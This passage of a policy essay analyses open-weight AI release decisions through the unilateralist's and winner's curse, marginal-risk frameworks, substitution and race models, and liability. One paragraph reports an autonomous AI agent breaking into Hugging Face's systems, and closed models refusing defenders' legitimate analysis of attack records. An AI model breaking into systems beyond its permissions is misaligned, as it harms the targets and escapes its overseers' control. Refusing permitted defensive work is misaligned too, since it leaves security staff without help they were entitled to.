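| 15 | 15% | 42.6% | 17.7% |
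| Very many | Almost 0% | 42.3% | 19.2% |

It would be odd for a company to decide by tossing a coin, but Duggan and Martinelli regard the randomising as an artefact of having only two signals. They divide each signal into a range of equally informative values and show that a cutoff within the range has the same effect as the coin. For example, among developers that all passed the same test, only those above some further mark would publish, even if that mark carried no information about V.

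The last row of the table comes from letting n grow while r shrinks, so that nr approaches a fixed number c. The chance that nobody releases then approaches e^(−cp) if V is good and e^(−c(1−p)) if it is bad. Putting these into the condition for indifference gives

c = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

For p = 0.75, c is 2.2, so an average of 0.55 developers release when V is bad and 1.65 when it is good. In the bad case, the chance that at least one developer releases is 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%. In the good case, the chance that nobody releases is e^(−1.65), or 19%.

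This is much better than 15 naive developers would do, since they would release a bad capability 99% of the time. But careful developers still make poor use of the group's evidence. They are wrong in about 31% of cases, while one developer deciding alone would be wrong in 25%. They could do better if one of them followed its own signal and the rest never released. This is also an equilibrium, but they would have to agree on who decides.

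### Whether larger groups make fewer mistakes

The running example behaves differently. If V is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each group uses its own best threshold, both kinds of mistake become rarer as the group grows:

| Developers | Threshold | Mistaken release (V = −1) | Missed release (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 1.76 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 1.4% | 0.5% |

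The difference comes from how strong a single developer's evidence can be. With bell-shaped errors, an estimate of 1.76 favours a good V by 34 to 1, and an estimate of 2.63 by 192 to 1. Developers in a larger group can therefore require stronger evidence and still expect one of them to have it when V is good. But a pass-or-fail test that is right 75% of the time can never give a developer better evidence than 3 to 1, however many other developers there are.

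In a very large group, the error rates depend only on the strongest evidence that a developer could have. If that evidence is K to 1, the rate of mistaken releases approaches 1 − K^(−1/(K−1)) and the rate of missed releases approaches K^(−K/(K−1)). These rates are 23% and 8% at 10 to 1, and 4.5% and 1% at 100 to 1. Keeping the detail in each estimate therefore matters a lot. If the developers in the running example recorded only whether their estimates were positive or negative, each would be right 84% of the time, but a very large group would still make 32% of bad releases and miss 13% of good ones.

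Auction theorists had found the same dividing line. In *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, Milgrom (1979) proved that the winning bid approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows if and only if very high estimates are vastly more likely when the prize is valuable than when it is not. Normally distributed errors meet this condition, but two-valued signals don't. No bidder needs to know the value. As Milgrom and Weber explain, the winning bid also reveals an upper limit on the losing estimates, so it can contain more information than the winner had.

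Duggan and Martinelli proved that mistakes persist in juries that must be unanimous, however many jurors there are, if the strength of the evidence is limited in a sense they define. In one of their examples, the error rates are the same for every jury size. If the strongest possible evidence of innocence is three to one and both mistakes matter equally, the rates are 42% and 19%, as in the limit for developers. A revised version of *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* by Duggan and Martinelli (1999) adds that without the restriction on evidence, the chance of a mistake may fall to zero.

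Real evaluations of AI models may lie between these cases. A detailed test can give more information than a pass or fail, but an extremely favourable result doesn't always mean the model is extremely safe. The test may have been broken, or the developer may have failed to draw out what the model can do. If such failures are common enough, even the best results are only moderate evidence, and raising the threshold will eventually stop reducing errors.

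### What the threshold takes for granted

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every developer knows the prior and the distribution of errors, and knows that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same strategy. Each developer must also know how many others there are, because the threshold depends on that number. Bidders in most auctions are unsure how many rivals they have. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, show that under this uncertainty, winning with a low bid suggests that few rivals took part, so it is less of a bad sign about the prize. In their model, the curse is strongest for bidders in the middle and disappears at the bottom and the top. Bidders who expect many rivals have a reason to make the same bid even when their estimates differ, and the usual equilibrium, in which a higher estimate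 always means a higher bid, no longer exists. In one example, that equilibrium exists with an average of five bidders but not with nine.

The change in what winning means carries over to releases, although the breakdown itself does not carry over directly because it comes from competition over price. A developer can see that nobody has published a capability, but it often can't tell whether its rivals judged the capability and held back or haven't reached it yet. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to have no rivals or six. Because it may be alone, the lack of a release counts as evidence against releasing by at most two to one. In the running example, its best threshold falls to about 0.2, compared with 1.3 if it knew it had six rivals. That threshold is reasonable given what the developer knows, but if there are in fact seven developers and all of them reason this way, the chance that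 at least one releases when V is −1 is more than half.

The developers must also start from the same prior. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share a prior and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about real disputes, mainly because people rarely have identical priors. In the running example, four developers who believe that three quarters of such capabilities are beneficial would choose a threshold of about 0.75, but they would choose 1.28 if they believed that only a quarter were. When priors differ, the developers with the most favourable prior need the least evidence, so a form of the curse returns.

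A shared prior may not be enough if it is vague. In *Unanimity under Ambiguity*, Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024) study jurors who share prior beliefs but cannot settle on definite probabilities. They conclude that this ambiguity may drastically undermine McLennan's results on the quality of decisions under unanimity. This matters for new AI capabilities because developers have few past cases for judging how often a release does harm.

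The developers must also want the same thing. In the two-developer example, a private gain of only 0.16 from publishing would bring the threshold back to zero, even if the developer reasoned perfectly about V. The calculation doesn't allow for shared mistakes, since it treats each rival's decision to hold back as independent evidence. Finally, every developer has to correct for the curse. Against one naive rival, a careful developer's best threshold would be 0.84 rather than 0.54, and its caution would not stop the rival from publishing.

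Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the full calculation would typically be infeasible, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number. But a rough version would do almost as well. In the running example, the four developers still gain about 0.42 per capability with any threshold between 0.8 and 1.2.

Correcting for the curse is harder without a realistic idea of how large one's errors are. Suppose the four developers use a threshold of 1, but their errors are twice as large as they think. When V is −1, at least one of them releases in 49.9% of cases, as often as if they were naive and had judged their errors correctly. An oil company eventually learns by drilling how much its experts overestimated a tract, but a developer that withholds a model may never find out what the release would have done.

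## The view that one more release changes little and openness is worth its risks

Conformity and bid shading both prevent some good releases, so they are worthwhile only if bad releases are reasonably common. Many supporters of open weights doubt that bad releases are that common. They think V is usually positive, and close to zero when it isn't, because attackers can nearly always get something similar elsewhere.

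If they are right, the curse still exists but does little damage. In the running example, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, at least one of four naive developers releases in 92% of cases when V is −0.1, but the average loss is only 0.09, compared with 0.5 when V is −1. Caution also becomes harder to justify as harmful capabilities become rarer. If V is always either −1 or +1, and more than about 87% of capabilities are beneficial, four naive developers do better than four that use a threshold of 1. At 87%, a threshold of about 0.6 would do better than either, so some shading is still worthwhile, though less than a threshold of 1 implies.

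### The marginal-risk argument

The standard version of the claim that substitutes exist comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 position paper led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so does the internet. The paper therefore proposes six steps for analysing any kind of misuse. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. The paper applies these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six of the studies incomplete.

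The results depended on the threat. For automated searches for software flaws, the paper judged the marginal risk low, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. For fake sexual images of real people, it judged the risk considerable, because open image models had made them much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find.

The method has held up better than the finding about software. That finding depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes two closed models from April 2026 as making some of the largest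 jumps in skill the institute had seen.

A lack of evidence for added harm also does not show that the harm is small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. This is partly because few people measure it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts the marginal-risk approach but notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM series of open models.

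Whether one more open release changes much can depend on the baseline. An open model may add risk even when a closed model already has the same test score, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban users. The comparison should therefore include how well those controls work. The 2024 paper makes this point and also warns against assuming that closed release is safe. It says that its six steps are not a rule for deciding on releases, because they do not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

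### Defenders and concentrated power

The industry letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, goes further and argues that openness may make society safer. Its signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Google and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

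An incident that month supports both arguments. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. The company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with closed models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the intrusion.

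That is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but weaker evidence for releasing another, since GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the work.

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way. Security companies can help reduce risks by fixing software flaws, and suppliers can help by controlling the ingredients of dangerous weapons. Brooks fears that keeping open models behind the frontier would create "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses rent essential technology from a handful of companies. Open models are already widely used. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

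His rule is in tension with bid shading. When estimates of harm are uncertain, Brooks would allow the release, whereas a careful developer would demand a larger margin, because the most optimistic of several rough estimates is especially unreliable. The two positions are compatible if governments follow his rule and developers hold themselves to a higher standard than the law does. Brooks would even accept a law requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release. But he also wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a claim that is much harder to defend for hacking after the jumps of April 2026.

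### Whether wide access favours defenders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter within days. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that his company had never asked for a ban on open weights. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He drew on the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines to explain his worry about biology, where an attack could be quick and a defence would take years.

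The letter's security examples come from software, where a programmer who finds a flaw can often use the same model to write the repair, and can send it to every user at once. But a biologist who learns of a new pathogen still has to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. V could therefore be positive for one capability and strongly negative for another in the same set of weights, and a developer cannot release one without the other. Amodei would rely on testing before release to weigh the two.

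Rare but severe cases also weaken the earlier calculation about the share of beneficial capabilities. Suppose nine capabilities in ten have a V of +1, and the tenth has a V of −10, with errors ten times as large because such harms are so hard to estimate. Four naive developers would release the harmful one in 49.9% of cases. Their average gain would be 0.4 per capability, less than half what it would be if they never released a harmful one. So even if V is usually positive, that does not settle whether independent release is a good policy.

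### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, formalizes the argument about substitutes. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to the same capability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train its own model on a closed model's outputs, or use a foreign release, but a small hospital's security team usually can't do any of these.

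Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still lacks one after t years is then e^(−λt), and release helps only in those cases. If the capability is worth q to the group, release adds on average

q × e^(−λt)

At his baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the capability is equally useful to every group, the position after one year is:

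| Group | Has a substitute without the release | Share of the capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Release therefore adds more to defenders than to the sophisticated attackers who worry governments most. But this result depends on the rates, which Commey chose for illustration. With rates of 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would instead add 82% of the capability for the attackers and 22% for the defenders.

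Even at the baseline, opportunistic attackers, who would download a model but not steal or build one, gain the most from release, so the percentages alone do not show whether release is a good idea. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in the hands of sophisticated attackers. The harm that release prevents through defenders then exceeds the harm it adds through sophisticated attackers by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. That advantage disappears if opportunists as a group would do more than about 11% as much harm with the full capability as sophisticated attackers would. This calculation leaves out the wider economic benefits of openness, which favour release, and the inability to recall the weights, which counts against it.

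When Commey includes these other effects, the ranking of policies is unsettled. At his baseline, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing it immediately with safeguards is a close second, well ahead of permanent restriction. He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on how widely the assumptions vary. Permanent restriction did best in 8% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them.

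Commey's results do give some support to the argument about concentrated power. Closed systems can suffer their own disasters, such as a security breach or political capture of the provider. As he raised the assumed harm from such events from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of cases favouring permanent restriction fell from 26% to 13%.

The model takes the speed of substitution as given, but substitutes can come from rival developers, so in the four-developer example that speed depends partly on what the other three decide. If each expects another to publish soon, each can conclude that its own release would add almost nothing. All four may then publish a capability that none of them would have released alone, and their expectation would be correct only because they all shared it.

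### Giving defenders the model first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) examine the head start more closely in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a developer chooses when attackers get a new model, and attackers and defenders then race over a few software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write and test a repair, send it out and wait for users to install it. If both get the model at the same time, the defender falls behind. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses barely changed.

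When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the previous model, the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations for each new model. This counts against the letter's claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', since in the game they need better ones. But a panel of five AI-simulated experts estimated each model's abilities, and the game assumed that the attacker could not get the new model during the head start.

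In Commey's model, attackers can find a substitute. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated a best head start of 168 days with two flaws to repair. At Commey's baseline rates, a typical selected defender would have protection in place within those 168 days and before attackers found a substitute in about 58% of cases. A rival could also end the head start early by publishing a similar model, so the length of the head start would depend on the developer keenest to release.

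### How long a closed lead lasts

The claim that a single release decides little depends on how soon another would follow. AISI measured this for hacking by finding which earlier closed model each leading open model performed most like. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which were set at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

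AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks. One was a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which it estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treated the network tests as weaker evidence because there were few of them, and the networks had no active defenders. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the later GLM-5.3 near the upper end of AISI's range.

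An open model can also add risk by being cheaper to run, even if it cannot do anything new. At advertised prices, a long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but someone with a small budget could run it many more times.

An average lag can hide large differences between releases. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, 100 days after releasing Kimi K3's weights. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs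 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first open model to match a leading closed model from June on a set of harder simulated networks. The tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it is hard to say the November release changed nothing.

A release has a smaller effect if a rival would soon have matched it. In the original example, publication brought a benefit of 30 and a harm of 36. Suppose that both build up evenly over three years, after which the capability no longer matters. A developer that publishes six months before a rival is then responsible for a sixth of each, a benefit of 5 and a harm of 6, and V goes from −6 to −1. This supports the claim that one release changes little, but the benefit falls by the same proportion as the harm, so supporters of openness cannot count the full benefit of a release and only six months of its harm.

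Six months may also matter more than this even spread implies. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. If defenders use that time to fix the most serious flaws, a later release does less harm.

### Repeated decisions

Developers do not decide about a capability once. Each new model reaches or passes the level that its predecessor reached, so a company that held back in spring faces the same question again in summer. The capability stays private only if every developer says no every time. With N naive developers deciding k times, and new independent errors each time, the chance of a mistaken release is

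1 − F(−V)^(Nk)

For four developers and a V of −1, the 75% chance after two rounds rises to 87% after three, or less if some errors carry over. The small effect of each release is therefore no protection by itself, because developers who release often have many chances to be wrong.

Careful developers have the same problem to a lesser degree. With a threshold of 1, their chance of a mistaken release rises from 8.8% in one round to 24% in three. If they expected three rounds, they should raise the threshold to about 1.64, as twelve developers deciding once would. That would lower the three-round chance to 5%.

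The problem arises when a developer treats each review as a new chance to approve release, even though three reviews together contain more information than one. If each of the four naive developers waited for three independent estimates and acted on their average, at least one would release by mistake in only 16% of cases. A developer that keeps its earlier assessments and asks what has changed since gets some of this advantage without sharing anything with its rivals.

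### The moving baseline

Each open release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add beyond that of existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The next developer could include gpt-oss in the same comparison, and a new model appears to add less as the public ones become more capable.

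This would not be a problem if developers measured both benefit and harm accurately. If every release has a positive V compared with the situation just before it, the total is positive too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small additions to risk end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. That can happen if developers check only whether the added harm is small, not whether the added benefit is larger, or if they misjudge either one.

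Suppose the capability in the original example becomes public in six equal steps, each with a benefit of 5, a harm of 6 and a V of −1. When the four naive developers judged the whole capability at once, with errors of up to 12, they released it in 68% of cases, for an average loss of 4.1. If the errors shrink in proportion to the steps, to at most 2, each step also has a 68% chance of release and the average total loss is the same. If the errors stay as large as before, each step has a 91% chance of release and the average total loss rises to 5.5. The errors probably shrink, but by less than the steps do, because much of the uncertainty is about what attackers would do with a capability, and that is not much easier to predict for a small step than for the whole.

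Rules that compare open models with the closed frontier have a related weakness, because the frontier moves. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them, which makes sense for a single release. But in December 2026, AISI reported that the gap on cyber tasks had broadly held while open models had become more capable. A developer could stay six months behind indefinitely and still publish a more dangerous model each year.

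Tse and colleagues partly answer this by adding fixed limits on unacceptable outcomes and asking developers to review regularly whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. Better defences would also help, since they reduce the harm that each new model can add. But once the cumulative risk reaches the limit, risks from earlier releases, which nobody can now withdraw, may lead the next developer to hold back a model that adds very little.

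## The view that incentives, more than errors, decide who releases

The developers described so far disagree about V but mostly want to release only when it is positive. Economists who study AI companies usually start from profit instead. In their view, the developer that releases has the most to gain from releasing, or the least to lose if the release does harm. It may be no more optimistic about V than its rivals.

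### Adding private stakes to the decision

Let g be a developer's private gain from publishing, in the same units as V, and let s be the share of the social value that it counts as its own concern. The developer releases if

g + s × (its estimate of V) > 0

The gain g includes new customers, reputation and damage to a rival's business, minus any sales the developer loses by giving the model away, so it can be negative. The share s may come from conscience or fear of lawsuits. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* similarly describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm that it internalises.

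Dividing by s shows that the developer releases when its estimate exceeds −g/s. With a gain of 0.5, a developer that counts all of V releases at any estimate above −0.5, and one that counts only a quarter of V releases at any estimate above −2. A developer that counts none of V releases whenever g is positive, whatever its test results.

When N developers have the same stakes, the chance that at least one releases is

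P = 1 − F(−V − g/s)^N

In the running example, with V at −1 and every developer counting all of it, a gain of 0.5 lowers each developer's chance of holding back from 84.1% to 69.1%. All four then hold back in only 23% of cases, so the chance of a mistaken release rises from 49.9% to 77%. Other gains and losses have these effects on four naive developers:

| Private gain from publishing | Release when V = −1 | Release when V = +1 |
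|---|---|---|
| +1 | 93.8% | Almost 100% |
| +0.5 | 77.1% | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| −2 | 0.5% | 49.9% |

When developers have different stakes, the one that releases need not be the most optimistic. In the original example, four developers estimated V at +3, −3, −8 and −14, and the truth was −6. If the first sells access to its model and would lose 4 by publishing, it holds back, because −4 + 3 is negative. If the third would gain 2 and counts only a fifth of V, it publishes, because 2 − 8/5 is positive. The third developer's estimate is more pessimistic than the truth, so correcting it would give that developer a stronger reason to publish.

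Most cases will involve both kinds of selection. Suppose the ratio g/s and the errors both follow bell curves with the same spread across developers. On average, the keenest of four developers then overestimates V by 0.73 and has a ratio 0.73 above the typical developer's. If all four had the same ratio, it would overestimate V by 1.03. If the ratios vary twice as much as the errors, the overestimate falls to 0.46 and the gap in ratios rises to 1.84. Strong private motives therefore reduce the winner's curse in the strict sense but make harmful releases more likely.

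### Who pays for a mistake

A company that bids 10 for an oil tract worth 7 loses 3 of its own money, so self-interest gives it a reason to bid below its estimate of the tract's value. The loss appears in its accounts, and if it keeps overbidding, it will either learn to bid less or run out of money.

Most of the harm from a model release falls on people other than the developer. Suppose a developer has a gain of 0.5, counts a fifth of V, and publishes a capability with a V of −1. By its own accounting, it gains 0.3. It would regret the release only if V were below −2.5, so it may learn from experience to publish again. Armstrong makes a similar point about leaded petrol, whose designer faced no check if the product proved dangerous. Armstrong concludes that the designer should have taken much more care, but that care would have depended on his conscience, whereas bidders in an auction are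 careful because they fear a loss.

Private gain also makes developers that reason carefully more willing to release. In the earlier example of two developers, a small gain cancelled the whole correction for the curse. For four developers that count all of V, with V equally likely to be −1 or +1, a gain of 0.30 does the same if each developer that publishes gets it whether or not others publish too. This gain equals the net harm that a developer with an estimate of exactly zero expects from its release when all four use a threshold of zero, allowing for the chance that someone else publishes anyway.

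Beyond that point, each developer lowers its threshold, so a rival is more likely to publish and any one release is less likely to change the outcome. The expected harm from publishing shrinks while the gain stays the same, so developers keep lowering their thresholds until all four publish whatever their tests show. This result depends on developers still gaining when rivals also publish. If a developer profits only when it is the sole publisher, a gain of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.75, and mistaken releases rise from 8.8% to 15%.

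### Which developers gain from openness

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examined which language models their developers opened. A model that scored 10 points higher on a 100-point benchmark than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Other things equal, the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers. Habibi explains both patterns by saying that a company chooses between selling access now and letting outsiders improve a technology it can use in its other products. A company with many such products gains more from the improvements.

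The first pattern also fits a concern about harm, since a developer worried about misuse would hold back its strongest models. That concern doesn't explain the second pattern as well, because big companies have no obvious reason to think the same model is safer than smaller companies do. But the paper appeared in January 2025, so it doesn't cover most of the Chinese models that now lead the field.

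Developers' later choices also vary with their business. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. OpenAI released the open gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed. A participant interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that start-ups were unlikely to open their models because access to the model is their main product. However, DeepSeek and Z.ai advertise paid access and also publish weights.

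In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) propose that a developer's decision to open a model depends on its place in the race. In their model, each developer cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. Opening a model brings the developer improvements from outside contributors, but rivals can also learn from it. The developer opens its model if the improvements exceed the help it gives to whichever rival would then be strongest.

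Suppose three developers have models with capability scores of 100, 90 and 70. If the leader opens its model, it might gain 5 from outside help while the second developer gains 8, which would cut its lead from 10 to 7, so it stays closed. If the developer at 70 opens its model, it might also gain 5, while the leader, which has little to learn from a weaker model, gains 1. The gap narrows from 30 to 26, so the trailing developer releases. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In that paper, the developer keeps a strong model closed because it can sell access, and opens a weaker one partly so that other firms will improve it.

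*Why Open Source?* treats open weights more directly than the other models of AI races discussed here, since it lets developers open a model partially and gives open weights as the example. But it has no term for harm. It measures social welfare as total scientific progress, which amounts to setting s at zero and leaving V out. It can explain why a trailing developer would want to publish, but it can't be used to judge whether the release is a mistake. Mladenovic and colleagues also warn that the predictions are very sensitive to the exact gains, because opening a model can change which rival is the developer's best.

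### Races in which everyone takes risks

Models that do include harm mostly concern release or development in general. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) imagines two companies whose models improve with time. The first to release takes the larger share of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. In the baseline case, where the first to release gets 70% of the market, both release at time 0.38, although the best time for society is 2.64.

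The race causes almost all of this haste. A single company with no rival and no concern for harm would wait until 2.40. By then its model would be good enough that ignoring the remaining harm would make society only slightly worse off. In the release condition, the private gain from moving first does more damage than the low share of V that the companies count.

Qi assumes that a better model does less harm, which is reasonable for faults that developers fix with more work. But harm from misuse of open weights often increases as models improve, because a more capable model can help an attacker more. In an extension, Qi lets a company publish its model openly, which earns nothing directly but weakens the first mover's advantage. A slower company with other products to sell may prefer this. The leader then releases even earlier, to make money before the open model arrives, so the overall effect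 on welfare could be good or bad.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies how tightly rivals restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful in a contest for a prize, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits every player. In equilibrium, all the players choose the same restrictions, because a player that is stricter than the loosest one gives up power without making anyone safer. The player that values the prize most determines how strict the restrictions can be. As with the four developers above, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody shows any restraint.

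Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this problem is usually worst with two players. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what each player would lose in a catastrophe, and a 10% advantage in power gives one of two rivals a 57% chance of winning. If risk rises evenly as restrictions loosen, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two rivals and about 5% with four. The risk falls because a small advantage is less likely to win against more rivals, while each player still has as much to lose from a catastrophe. If the same advantage instead gave one of two rivals a 95% chance of winning, the risk would be 42%.

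Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds by contrast that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan models the speed of research, and in the model full sharing of findings would end the race. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. That figure assumes the contest is removed before laboratories are made to count the whole danger. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

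These models show that people who understand a danger, and would suffer from it themselves, may still take the risk if a rival could win by taking it first. None of the models measures the behavior of real companies, and neither Polborn nor Gan models the publication of weights.

### When private interest prevents good releases

Private incentives can also keep useful models closed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income, its data about users and its hold over customers, even if secrecy does not improve security. Xu and colleagues describe an established developer that sometimes restricts openness because published tools and information would make it easier for a customer to switch to a rival's model.

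If all four developers would lose 2 by publishing, they would miss half of the beneficial releases when V is +1. A private loss of 1 could help, because naive developers would then release only at estimates above 1, which is about the threshold that careful developers would choose. That would be a coincidence, since nothing ties the profits from selling access to the size of the typical error.

Usually some developers gain from openness while others lose. Suppose three would lose 2 by publishing and the fourth would gain 0.5. When V is −1, at least one releases in 31% of cases, almost exactly the rate for the fourth developer alone. When V is +1, at least one releases in 96% of cases. So the number of developers that matters for the curse is closer to the number whose private stakes leave them willing to publish on a moderately good estimate than to the number with a capable model.

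This also changes what the fourth developer should infer when its rivals hold back. If they were careful and had no private stakes, their holding back would favour a V of −1 over +1 by about 7.5 to 1. If each would lose 2 by publishing, they would probably hold back whether V was −1 or +1, so their holding back would favour −1 by only 1.7 to 1. A developer that cared only about V would then need a threshold of about 0.26 instead of 1. Supporters of open weights therefore have a fair reason to discount the caution of companies that sell closed models.

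### Making developers bear the harm

If a developer publishes because others will pay for the damage, the natural remedy is liability, which raises the share of V that the developer counts. Liability matters most when the developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, because it gives the developer a reason to act on that knowledge. A developer that expects to pay for bad releases also has a financial reason to learn to shade, as an oil company does.

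Suppose each of the four naive developers has a private gain of 0.5 and counts only a quarter of V. These steps would reduce mistaken releases:

| Step, added to those above it | Release when V = −1 | Release when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Liability makes developers count all of V | 77.1% | Almost 100% |
| A charge on publishing cancels the private gain | 49.9% | 99.9% |
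| Developers use a threshold of 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |

Shading alone would do little here. If each developer subtracted 1 from its estimate but kept its private stakes, at least one would still release in 93.8% of cases when V is −1.

Qi's results support using more than one remedy. A tax equal to the harm moves release from 0.38 to 0.78 and closes 54% of the welfare gap. The rest remains because the tax does not stop companies from racing for the market. In the model, a minimum quality standard closes the whole gap, provided the regulator knows where to set it.

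*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also suggests that personal risk may not be enough to deter unsafe development. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half but increased their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option. In exploratory analyses, they chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The game had modest stakes and both maximum risks were high, so companies might respond more to a large fine.

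Existing law does not yet make developers take much more of V into account. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that California penalises frontier developers that fail to report critical safety incidents, but its law creates no new liability for the harm itself. Ordinary lawsuits remain possible, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against relying on them because judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first safety standards.

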